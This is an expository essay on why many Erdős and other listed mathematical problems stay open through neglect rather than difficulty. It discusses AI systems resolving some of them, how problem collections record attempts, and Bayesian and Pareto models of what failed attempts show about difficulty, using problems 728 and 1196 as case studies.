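# Open problems that are open through neglect rather than difficulty

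## What a list of open problems records

An open problem in mathematics is a question that someone has posed and that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. Mathematicians collect these questions in lists, partly to guide research and partly to keep track of them. A typical list labels every question "open", regardless of how much work has gone into it. Experts have worked on some of the questions for decades without success. Others were posed in an old paper, and few people with the relevant training, perhaps none, have ever spent a week on them.

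For a long time, the reason a problem was still open mattered mostly to mathematicians deciding what to work on. That changed in late 2025, when AI systems began to resolve problems from the list of Erdős problems, and AI companies began to present the results as evidence of what their systems could do. To resolve a problem is to prove or disprove the conjecture, or otherwise to settle the question as its author intended. What a resolved problem shows about the AI depends largely on why the problem was still open.

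### Erdős and Bloom's site

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician and a leading figure of his century in number theory and in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. He wrote more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he lived for years out of a suitcase and left problems in papers and letters around the world. He often offered to pay a prize himself, from $10 or $25 for a small question to thousands of dollars for one he thought important or hard. Nobody had a complete record of the problems. UCSD's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* covers graph theory, the study of networks of points and links, which was only one of the many fields he worked in.

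Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a fuller record in early 2023. He had found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, so he put a couple of hundred on a website, erdosproblems.com, mainly for his own use. In a blog post that Quanta Magazine quotes, he wrote that modern techniques might clear up many of the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". So he suspected from early on that some of the problems were open only because nobody had tried current methods on them.

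Each problem has a number and a page with its statement, its status, the prize if Erdős offered one, and remarks on partial results with references. Since August 2025 readers have been able to leave comments. They can also flag a problem as one they are working on, or as one that looks difficult or tractable. In the site's answers to common questions, Bloom explains that he rewords statements he finds hard to follow, and that he aims to include the interesting problems rather than everything Erdős ever asked. He includes any question that Erdős offered money for or put on a published list of problems, but not a query at the end of a long technical lemma about whether the bound could be improved. He also includes some problems that began with other mathematicians, because Erdős liked and repeated them.

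The list keeps growing, so any count needs a date. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site held 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, 685 of them open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Google DeepMind, gives 1,179 problems for January 2026, 483 of them solved. Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved and 652 open by August 2026. The latest database snapshot in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, from 17 October 2026, has 1,221 problems, 576 resolved and 645 not.

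The number of open problems therefore hardly changed over a year in which people tried a great many AI systems on them. The first snapshot that Willems charts, from September 2025, has 640 unresolved problems, five fewer than the latest. In the thirteen months between them, contributors marked 177 problems as newly resolved, but the site also added about 230 new ones, roughly three quarters of them open. Another 54 were added with existing solutions, which raised the solved total although nobody had solved them in the meantime. The date of a status change shows only when the entry was updated, so the solutions to some of the 177 may be decades older.

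### What "open" means there

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians who wrote the chapters on Erdős problems for Bubeck and colleagues, write that in practice an open listing means roughly that at least one professional mathematician "attempted and failed to find a previously published solution" on the internet. The listing therefore records a literature search, but not whether that mathematician or anyone else tried to solve the problem.

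A literature search can easily miss a published solution. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually found a 1976 paper that solved it, but its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", gives a searcher little to go on. Bloom tells readers that the database is not up to date and asks them not to assume that a problem listed as "unsolved" really is. Since late 2025, he and others have also posted failed searches, in which an AI model looked for a published solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that the literature contains no solution.

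It is also not always clear when a problem stops being open. Of the 645 unresolved problems in the October snapshot, Willems lists 593 as completely open. For another 40, a finite computation could in principle prove the conjecture, refute it or decide it either way, though the computation may be far too long to run. For the last 12, the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove the statement, cannot disprove it, or can do neither. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion thread among people who write Erdős problems in computer-checkable form, Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out that Bloom's site colours problems in this last group green, as it does solved ones. Bloom replied that the status is only a summary, "sometimes somewhat arbitrary", of the fuller description on the page. He thinks it is partly a matter of taste whether a problem counts as solved when someone has proved the claim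 for all sufficiently large numbers but left a finite check undone.

Open status is therefore best read as provisional: the curator does not know of a solution.

### Four reasons for one label

A problem may be labelled open because it is hard. The unit distance problem, number 90 on the site, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the answer grows only slightly faster than n. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom count the problem among the famous ones in its field, the subject of numerous papers and partial results. It stayed open until May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, number 508, asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have shown that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the problem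 was still open in August 2026.

Other problems are neglected, meaning that they are still open mainly because they have had few serious attempts or none. A serious attempt is sustained work by someone with the relevant training, as opposed to a glance at the problem or a search for a reference. Problem 652 seems to be an example of neglect. An AI system at Google DeepMind resolved it in December 2025, during a run over 700 open problems, and Feng and colleagues note that the solution follows immediately from results already in print. They add that the right expert could easily have settled any of the open questions their system answered. This doesn't prove that no expert had tried Problem 652, but one who had would probably have solved it.

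Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who keeps a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems, has warned against reading too much into a problem's age. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he estimates that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and thinks many of the easier ones never had serious study. A problem that has been open for fifty years may therefore be one that nobody has seriously tried to solve.

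Some problems listed as open had already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333. He wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved on its own and no human had resolved before. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Sawhney and Sellke, using OpenAI's model GPT-5 to search, found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and their account in Bubeck and colleagues shows how such solutions get lost. The paper that answers problem 515 proves a more general theorem, uses different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Problem 1043 is answered in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind that comment is in an earlier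 paper in German. Problem 1089 was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors, according to Feng and colleagues, seem not to have noticed that they had resolved an Erdős problem.

The remaining possibility is that the statement is wrong. The Google DeepMind system found a correct, non-trivial solution to problem 75 as listed, but the team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had meant a different question. The site had transcribed his 1995 paper accurately, and the mistake was in the paper. Other errors are more ordinary, like the misprint that Sawhney and Sellke corrected in problem 1041. The October snapshot flags 11 problems as ambiguously worded, which includes only the cases somebody has noticed.

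A reader of the list cannot tell these cases apart by their labels. The shared name is also misleading. Epoch AI points out in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that "Erdős problem" suggests a uniform standard, as "Millennium Prize Problem" does. A few of the problems became central to whole subfields, but many never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort once somebody tried.

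### Correct proofs and significant ones

Much of the recent AI work on the list comes from AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The agent that Adamczewski and Bloom describe has a command line, a text editor, software for algebra and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it can delegate parts of the job to subordinate agents. It works on a problem until it has a proof or a disproof, or has used up $300 or 72 hours.

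Somebody has to check whatever an agent produces, and expert checking is slow. One alternative is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI writes the conjecture and then the argument in Lean, and the program accepts the argument only if each step follows from what came before. In September 2025, under 1% of the resolved problems in the database had a solution in Lean; by October 2026, according to Willems's figures, 54% did.

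Formalizing a proof can take a lot of work, though. The AI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI attributes the length mainly to one deep theorem. The paper could cite it, but nobody had yet written it in Lean, so the Lean version had to prove it from first principles.

Lean determines whether a proof establishes the statement as written. If the statement differs from what Erdős intended, as with problem 75, a verified proof can still leave his question unanswered. Lean also cannot show whether the answer was already in a journal in 1977 or whether the result matters. Judging its importance takes people who know the field.

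The same site listed both problem 397 and the unit distance problem as open, but their solutions differed greatly in significance. Two separate AI efforts found the same simple, correct counterexample to problem 397. Feng and colleagues later learned that the problem was a variant of a 2012 question for Chinese school students competing for places on their country's mathematical olympiad team. Timothy Gowers, of Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that if a human had submitted the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

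What a solved problem shows about an AI depends on why the problem was still listed as open. If the solution was already in print, the system either searched well or reproduced something from its training data without recognising the source. If the problem was misstated, solving it may only require finding a loophole in the wording, though problem 75 took real mathematics. If the problem was neglected, the system has done what a specialist could probably have done with some free time. That is useful, because specialists have little free time, but it is weak evidence that the system can solve problems they can't.

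The inference is much stronger where capable people had made serious attempts and failed, since the system must then have found something they missed. Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious even then, because a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone happened to overlook, and it can take experts a good while to work out whether a solution contains a new idea. To tell which inference applies, one needs to know who had tried the problem before and how hard. The remarks under an entry record partial results, but usually not the work of a mathematician who spent a month on the problem and got nowhere.

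## Why some questions are never seriously tried

Mathematicians pose far more questions than they have time to work on. They can pose one in a minute at the end of a lecture, or in a sentence in the last section of a paper. Anyone who wants to answer it must first work out exactly what it means and what others have proved, and may then need weeks or months to solve it. One dataset, which its compilers filtered with a language model, contains 890 apparently unproved conjectures from papers posted between 2 February and 17 March 2026. That is about twenty a day, not counting questions that authors did not call conjectures.

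Erdős posed thousands of questions, and until recently most people who could have answered one were unlikely to come across it. According to Quanta Magazine, an institute in Hungary had scanned many of his papers, but a number theorist would still have had to find the right paper, notice the question, and check several decades of later work for an answer.

### What an attempt costs and what it earns

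Suppose that a serious attempt on a problem takes effort c, succeeds with probability p, and brings a benefit V if it succeeds. The attempt is worth making only if pV is larger than c. Nobody actually does this calculation, and V is partly enjoyment, but the comparison helps explain how an easy problem can stay open. Suppose a specialist has an even chance of settling a question in three weeks. Over many such questions, each answer would take six weeks on average. If the answer fills two pages and interests five people, the specialist will probably spend that time on something else, and the question stays open even though p is one half. With a famous problem, V may be so large that people keep trying even when p is tiny.

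V is often small because a short answer to an isolated question may not make a publishable paper, and a career in mathematics depends on papers. *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides by Tao (2026), describes a profession whose institutions and incentives took shape when proofs were scarce and finding one often required great expertise. Under those conditions, it made sense for experts to save their time for questions that might lead to further results.

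Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, shows that a question can stay open even when known methods would solve it. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price obtained a solution from OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one in print. But Tao pointed out that the methods of an older paper by the number theorist Carl Pomerance also solve the problem. Pomerance already had the necessary tools, but he wrote a short note showing how to apply them only after the AI's solution had drawn attention to the question. Tao partly attributes the neglect to the original wording, which was faulty and allowed trivial solutions that Erdős cannot have wanted. Anyone who considered the problem as originally worded had the extra work of repairing it first.

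It is also hard to guess p in advance. A mathematician who finds a fifty-year-old question with no record of attempts cannot tell whether nobody has tried it or twenty people have failed and kept quiet. A cautious one assumes that others have failed and leaves the problem alone, so it gets older and looks harder to the next reader.

Even the person who posed a problem may not know how seriously others have tried to solve it. *Even more on AI and math* describes two problems in theoretical computer science that a researcher first posed in 2015 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. The researcher had worked on both and passed them on to people who asked for open problems. Nobody came back with a solution, but the researcher is unsure how hard anyone else tried. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made only partial progress when the researcher tried it, but a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then got a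 solution to the first problem from the same model. That problem had received at least one serious attempt, but the researcher cannot say how many more there were.

Somebody could find the easy problems by working through a whole list, but many attempts would fail for each success, and failures earn little credit. Tao told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that scouring big lists for easy problems is "tedious and thankless and not something humans want to do". Mathematicians more often choose a problem because it fits a method they know, because colleagues care about it, or because a doctoral student could finish it in time. AI systems help mainly by lowering the cost of each attempt. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team put the cost of its agent's work at a few hundred dollars per problem, much less than a specialist's salary for three weeks.

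### How other collections choose their problems

Bloom's site began with Erdős's questions, most of which he asked in passing. Mathematicians who wanted to exchange problems started the Kourovka Notebook, a collection in group theory (the algebraic study of symmetry). M. I. Kargapolov proposed it in February 1965 at a symposium in Kourovka, a village near Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, and a new issue has appeared every two to four years since. More than 500 people have contributed problems, which appear with the proposer's name. The current editors, Khukhro and Mazurov (2014, updated 2026), report in *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* that more than three quarters of the problems in the first two issues have been solved.

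For comparison, 47.2% of the problems on Bloom's site counted as resolved in October 2026, by Willems's figures. The Kourovka problems may have received more attention, since group theorists are a fairly compact community and a reader who wonders what a question means can write to the person who asked it. They may also have been easier, since a contributor to the Notebook often asks about the next step in current work. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Bloom's list also keeps growing, so his percentage, unlike the Kourovka figure, does not follow a fixed set of problems over time.

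The 20 problems still open from the 1965 issue vary in how precisely they are stated. The first, which the editors mark as well known, is a yes-or-no question about whether two non-zero elements of a certain algebraic system can multiply to zero. Ten of the others require a description, a classification or a set of conditions. Problem 1.46, for example, is to find "what conditions ensure" that one kind of subgroup inherits a property from another. It is hard to say what would count as a complete answer, so such a problem can stay on the list even after people have done useful work on it. V. P. Platonov, who proposed Problem 1.74, made a rare comment on difficulty. He thought one case would need little effort and the general case would probably be complicated.

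Other collections involve only one person's judgment, or hardly any. Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, keeps a list of 100 open problems that he chose himself, so an expert has at least thought about each one. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, is much less selective about conjectures. Contributors add them to entries as remarks, often after noticing a pattern in the first few hundred terms. Such a conjecture may have interested nobody but the contributor.

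Each of the 890 conjectures from early 2026 had an author who thought it worth stating in a paper, but the dataset's compilers used a small language model to judge whether it was still open, how interesting it was and how easily someone might resolve it. The compilers are not experts in the fields concerned, and they advise readers to be sceptical of those judgments. Some of the conjectures were only weeks old when the dataset appeared, so the lack of a proof by then is not evidence that they are difficult.

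Several newer collections pool the older ones. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from a team at Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a repository of 7,559 statements written in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. They come from Bloom's site, the OEIS, Green's list, the Kourovka Notebook, Wikipedia, recent papers and elsewhere. Somebody has to be willing and able to write each problem in Lean, which adds another filter. More than half of the statements are from number theory and combinatorics. The website Left to Solve, which invites people to set their own AI agents to work on open problems, listed 57,410 of them in late November 2026, but only 1,939 had a statement in Lean.

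A few lists include only problems that experts have already discussed. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences chose its *23 Mathematical Challenges* from more than 100 suggestions, which it gathered at a one-day symposium and from leading researchers. It favoured problems that would be worth investigating even if nobody solved them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, all the problems in one part of its collection had received some serious study, although their contributor warns that mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty. An unsolved problem on either list is less likely to be open through neglect than one picked at random from the OEIS.

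### What the collections record about attempts

The Kourovka editors record progress well. They move solved problems to an archive with a reference to the full solution, and they add comments on partial results. Under Problem 2.45, for example, they cite a 1983 paper with counterexamples to one half of a conjecture and note that the other half remains open. They have also removed a few problems at the proposers' request, because the problems were ill-conceived or later work had made them irrelevant. Erdős is dead and cannot withdraw his questions, so someone else has to decide what he meant by them. The Kourovka editors now also mark problems for which an AI system has proposed a solution that no mathematician has confirmed, and they ask readers to treat these as unsolved.

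Printed collections go out of date. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Joseph Myers discussed the book *Unsolved Problems in Geometry*, which never had a second edition. He warned that it would take a lot of work to find out which of its problems had been solved since 1991. A 1994 reprint lists the sections with "major progress" but gives no details. Someone who took a problem from the book today would first have to search thirty-five years of research to check that it was still open.

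*Formal Conjectures* describes a repository that tags each research problem as open or solved and links many of the solved ones to a computer-checked proof. Google DeepMind's proving system AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements, but the team uses these runs largely to catch mistakes in the Lean versions. When AlphaProof unexpectedly disproves a conjecture, the usual reason is that someone wrote the statement incorrectly.

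Left to Solve does record failed attempts. It has a page called the Graveyard for "every attempt handed back, and why", and it gives each problem an estimated difficulty from 1 to 100. But the attempts are mostly recent and were made by its users' AI agents, so they reveal little about what people tried before. The site's operators nevertheless write on its front page that every open problem there "has resisted mathematicians for years, often decades". They cannot know that about more than 57,000 problems, some of which may be conjectures that one contributor added to an OEIS entry and nobody else ever read closely.

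### What happened when the problems found an audience

Bloom's site gave people more reason to try the problems, though it made none of them mathematically easier. An attempt took less work because Bloom had already done much of the preparation. The site also gave solvers of minor problems a place to post an answer and, eventually, an audience that would read it.

From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before AI systems were solving many of the problems, the site changed the status of 111 from open to solved, between five and six a month. The first snapshot of the database that Willems charts, from September 2025, has about 350 resolved problems, so nearly a third of them had been listed as open at some point in the previous twenty months. Some of the 111 already had solutions, which users of the site had rediscovered or verified, so the figure includes old results as well as new mathematics.

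It is also unclear how many of the new solutions the site helped bring about. Mathematicians were solving Erdős problems long before 2023. Noga Alon of Princeton University estimates that he has solved a few dozen over his career. The 111 changes suggest that attention helped, but measuring by how much would require a count of the problems solved each year before the site existed.

The comment threads, which Bloom added at colleagues' suggestion, were mostly slight at first. Someone might give an example or remark that a problem looked hard, and nobody would reply. A few became collaborations between strangers. Tao (2025) reported that a project linking the site to the OEIS had, with some help from AI, found a published proof for an Erdős problem still marked open.

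Wouter van Doorn was among the people the comments drew in. He works for a customer support company, and about ten years earlier he had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics at KU Leuven in Belgium. In October 2025 he left the first comment on Problem 1102, which Erdős had posed in 1981. It concerns sets of square-free integers, which are integers with no repeated prime factor, such as 30 (2 × 3 × 5) but not 18 (2 × 3 × 3). In early November he posted progress he had made, without AI, towards an answer. Later that day Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but after some back and forth Tao agreed that the argument worked.

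Van Doorn says the collaboration could not have happened without the site, and the timing supports him. Bloom had catalogued fewer than 1,000 problems in August, so if he numbers them in order, he had added Problem 1102 at most a couple of months earlier. The question had been in the literature for 44 years, and within weeks of its joining the list, two people, one of them a Fields medallist, were working through an argument about it. This doesn't show that the problem was easy, or that nobody had looked at it since 1981. But van Doorn enjoyed the problem and did not need it to advance an academic career, so he could have reason to spend his evenings on it even if a professor did not.

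The same was true of much of the early AI work on the list. Bloom was surprised that, until the spring of 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though companies had stronger models of their own. Barreto and Price, for instance, were in their early twenties and had met on a chat server about AI.

### Whether the neglect is deserved

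Much of this neglect may be reasonable. In a series of posts on 8 September 2026, Tao (2026) argued that good open problems can run short even though the number of possible problems is infinite, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can produce an open problem by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Tao thinks the vast majority of such questions deserve no attention, because answering them seems unlikely to teach us anything else, or because they are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from trying. In *Math 2.0*, he makes the related point that problem-solving is only a proxy for the more valuable long-term goals of mathematics.

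If he is right, mathematicians who ignored an obscure question usually lost little by it, and resolving several hundred such questions may do little for the subject. But his argument is mainly about what a problem is worth, and a worthless problem can be easy or impossible. A lack of attempts does not by itself make a problem easy. Hardly anybody has tried to find the digit of pi, for example, and no computer could get that far with known methods.

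Experts sometimes leave a question untried because they can quickly see that current methods will not solve it. This judgment can be informed even without a serious attempt. A problem passed over for this reason is open because it is hard, even though it has no more recorded attempts than a neglected one. For Problem 728, by contrast, the methods already existed but nobody had applied them.

The Erdős problems are also a better sample than questions about the digits of pi, because Erdős thought they were worth asking and Bloom leaves out the most incidental ones. Both could misjudge a problem, but so could a mathematician who passes over it after five minutes. Someone has to work on a problem to find out whether it leads to other results.

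AI may now be changing which problems people neglect. In the same series of posts, Tao (2026) wrote that finding a promising problem has become the scarce part of research. In many areas, AI tools have flattened the differences in difficulty that mathematicians relied on to find good new questions. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can prompt a large AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. Tao worries that researchers will respond by keeping their best questions to themselves, which would do serious long-term damage to a field with a centuries-old tradition of openness. Public lists would then receive fewer of the questions most worth trying.

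Some people have also stopped working on problems that are already public. Tao has stepped back from the Erdős problem community to get on with his own work. Alon has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but no longer tries them. Now that AI has started to solve them, he thinks "there is no point anymore".

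## What failed attempts say about difficulty

A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a problem is hard, because a capable person can also fail on an easy problem by choosing a bad approach, making a mistake or running out of time. To see how quickly failures add up, suppose that half the problems on a list are easy and half are hard, and that a serious attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 on each easy problem and 0.01 on each hard one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

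If attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability 0.7^n on an easy problem and 0.99^n on a hard one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a problem with n failures behind it is easy is

0.7^n / (0.7^n + 0.99^n).

| Failed attempts | Chance that the problem is easy | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 41% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 1.9% |

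One failed attempt barely changes the chance that a problem is hard. After ten, almost every problem still open is hard, because people have solved the easy ones. The chance also depends on how many problems were easy to begin with. If nine in ten were, a problem with ten failures behind it would still have a 22% chance of being easy.

The same arithmetic applies to a list that mixes tried and untried problems. Suppose specialists make ten attempts on each of 500 problems from a list of 1,000 and never try the rest. About 7 of the 250 easy problems they try stay open, as do about 226 of the 250 hard ones. The 500 untried problems, half of them easy, also stay open. The list now has about 733 open problems, of which 257 are easy, and 250 of those easy problems are untried.

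If a newcomer no more able than the specialists tried each open problem once, they could expect to solve about 82, including about 78 that nobody had tried before. Without a record of attempts, we could only give every problem on this list the same 35% chance of being easy, which is too low for the untried problems (50%) and far too high for the others (3%).

### When nobody knows the scale of the difficulty

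In a series of posts in 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a continuous version, which is more realistic because real problems don't come in two kinds. He assumes that each problem has a threshold D, the amount of work that will solve it, and that anything less achieves nothing. For some problems we don't know D even to an order of magnitude. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He suggests a rough test for whether we are this uncertain, which is that for every X, we put the chance that D lies between X and 10X at no more than 30%.

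A simple way to represent such ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of D. A problem is then as likely to need between 1 and 10 days of work as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, up to some maximum M. If E days of work have already failed, D must lie somewhere between E and M. The chance that doubling the effort will succeed is the share of the remaining logarithmic range that a doubling covers:

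ln 2 / ln(M/E).

Let M be a million days, or about 2,700 years of one person's time. After one day of work on a problem, a second day has about a 5% chance of success. After 10,000 days, one more day has about a 0.002% chance. In this model, the chance of success falls greatly between one day of past work and 1,000, but hardly changes between 1,000 days and 1,100. Even a rough attempt history would therefore be useful if it got the order of magnitude right.

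Because the model guarantees a solution by day one million, it awkwardly makes later doublings of effort more promising than earlier ones. Doubling the effort from 10,000 days to 20,000 has a 15% chance of success, three times the chance from doubling one day to two. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum. The chance of success from the next day of work is roughly α/E, where E is the number of days already spent and α is a constant, so every doubling is equally promising. He points out that even this version implies that enough work will solve any problem, and some problems are impossible. A dozen of the Erdős problems already run into the limits of the usual axioms of set theory.

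He also warns that the curve will not be smooth when a slow but certain method exists and the amount of work it takes is known. This may be true of the 40 or so Erdős problems that a finite computation could settle. If the computation is feasible, much of the probability belongs at the amount of work it would take.

Tests of language models give the general picture some support. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses repeated attempts by models at the same benchmark problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially, as 0.7^n does. Across a whole benchmark, failures decline much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. The paper proves that this happens if and only if the problems' single-attempt success rates follow a power law near zero, which means there are enough very hard problems to slow the overall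 decline. The share of problems left unsolved then has the same form as in Cotton-Barratt's Pareto version. However, the problems had known answers, and each series of attempts came from one model.

Cotton-Barratt later extended his argument from single problems to whole fields of research. For a list of 600 open problems with D spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one day and a million days, it implies that 100 would take less than 10 days each, another 100 between 10 and 100 days, and so on. If nobody had tried any of them, a tool that made work ten times faster would make roughly another 100 solvable in the same time. Progress would look steady even though each batch was ten times harder than the one before.

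### Years open and work done

Data on real conjectures seem at first to contradict these models. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports what share were still open a given number of years after they were posed. The group used the Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical statistics. For each age at which conjectures were resolved, the method compares the number resolved with the number that had reached that age unresolved. Conjectures that are still open count up to their present age and then drop out of the calculation.

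An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100, fits the data closely. Such a curve implies a constant hazard, where the hazard is the chance that a problem still open is resolved in the next unit of time or effort. On this curve, the hazard is about 0.6% a year, whether a conjecture has been open for two years or 200. If long resistance were a sign of difficulty, the hazard should be lower for the older conjecture.

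Part of the answer is that the curve measures hazard per year, while the models above measure it per day of work. In the Pareto version, the next day of work succeeds with chance α/E. If the total work on a conjecture grows by a fixed percentage each year, because there are more mathematicians or because the conjecture has become famous, the chance of success per year stays the same even as the chance per day falls. If the total grows by 3% a year, for example, it doubles about every 23 years, and an annual hazard of 0.6% gives about a 13% chance of success per doubling. New methods from other parts of mathematics can also make an old problem easier without anyone working on it.

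The growth assumption may be reasonable for a famous conjecture, but not for most problems on a long list. Work on an obscure problem such as 1102 may stay near zero for decades and then jump when a website lists it. Estimating effort from the number of years a problem has been open would require a record of past attempts, which the lists rarely contain.

The choice of conjectures also distorts the curve. Bergal notes that an old conjecture is probably more likely to be remembered if someone eventually proved it, and that especially hard conjectures may be more notable. Both effects could make a falling hazard look constant. A conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes famous, so the sample lacks many of the quick solutions that would raise the hazard at young ages. Old conjectures that nobody solved may have been forgotten, which would raise the apparent hazard at old ages. The curve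 is also uncertain at old ages, where there are few data points. It still has some use for conjectures that are already famous, but it provides almost no information about the many little-known problems on a list, because the sample excludes them by design.

### Problem 1196

The table above also assumes that attempts are independent, so that ten failures are ten separate pieces of evidence. The attempts on Problem 1196, for example, were not independent.

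A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9} or the set of all primes. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved a related conjecture of Erdős in 2022 and had shown that the sum's limit as x grows is at most about 1.399. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he tried to lower that bound to 1 and got stuck, as others had before him, so the problem had not been neglected.

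On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, who did not know the problem's history, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model produced a proof in about 80 minutes. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor", and experts had to work out what it meant, but the argument was correct and there is now a version in Lean.

The idea behind it is fairly simple. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any chain in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. So the probabilities that a random chain passes through each member of a primitive set add up to at most 1. To prove the conjecture, it is enough to find a random chain that passes through each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a).

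Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain that much of the earlier work had in effect used one particular chain, which removes the largest prime factor at each step and so goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. The AI's proof instead removes a random factor. If q is a power of a prime p and divides n, the chain moves from n to n/q with probability log p / log n. From 12 it goes to 4 with a probability of 44%, and to 6 or 3 with 28% each, so larger primes are still more likely to be removed first. In a blog post with the same title, Tao (2026) shows that the older chain on its own gives a limit of about 1.78, because it increasingly selects numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than expected. The random choice removes that bias and lowers the limit to 1.

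Establishing what the failed attempts had in common took some time. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem began by rephrasing it in terms of probability, while GPT-5.4 Pro worked with the original formulation. But the successful proof also has a natural description in terms of probability, so the rephrasing cannot fully explain the failures. In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao first suggested that the mistake had been to move to a continuous setting, but another commenter objected that neither Erdős's original argument nor Lichtman's did so.

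Tao then revised his account. He wrote that the earlier arguments tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones used all its prime factors. Lichtman agreed. He had long wanted to extend his method to the k largest primes, but this led to a k-dimensional optimization problem that looked very complicated.

People kept starting in the same place, and that matters more here than the exact diagnosis. Tao told Scientific American that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Some earlier AI work seems to have started there too. Lichtman had occasionally asked contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about his optimization problem, with mixed results for small k. If those attempts failed, they were failures of his approach and are little evidence of how a model would do when given only the conjecture.

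Arb Research, a consultancy, ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, which helps show whether the success was a fluke. It asked the model not to search the internet. Eight of the runs ended in a claimed proof, according to Tao's quick reading, after between 38 and 67 minutes. One of the other two stopped after two minutes, perhaps because of a technical fault. None of the runs highlighted the chain used in the original proof, but almost all of them looked for some kind of random chain. Tao concluded that the problem had several natural approaches that made it "quite tractable".

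The conjecture had stood for sixty years and a leading specialist had failed to prove it, yet a publicly available model could apparently prove it about four times in five. The record of human attempts was a very poor guide to how hard the conjecture was for this model. It may also have been a poor guide to how hard it was for people, since Tao thinks there was "some kind of mental block".

### Counting attempts that share a starting point

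A small change to the first model shows how much a shared approach can matter. Suppose that everyone who tries a problem starts the same way, and that this start leads nowhere on half of the easy problems and half of the hard ones. On the rest, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 if the problem is easy and 0.02 if it is hard. A single attempt then has the same overall chances of success as before, 0.3 and 0.01. But after ten failures, the chance that the problem is easy is still more than a third, compared with 3% after ten independent failures. Ten failures with a shared start are weaker evidence of difficulty than two independent ones. If the problem is easy, the most likely explanation after the first few failures is that the start was bad, and more attempts of the same kind cannot rule that out.

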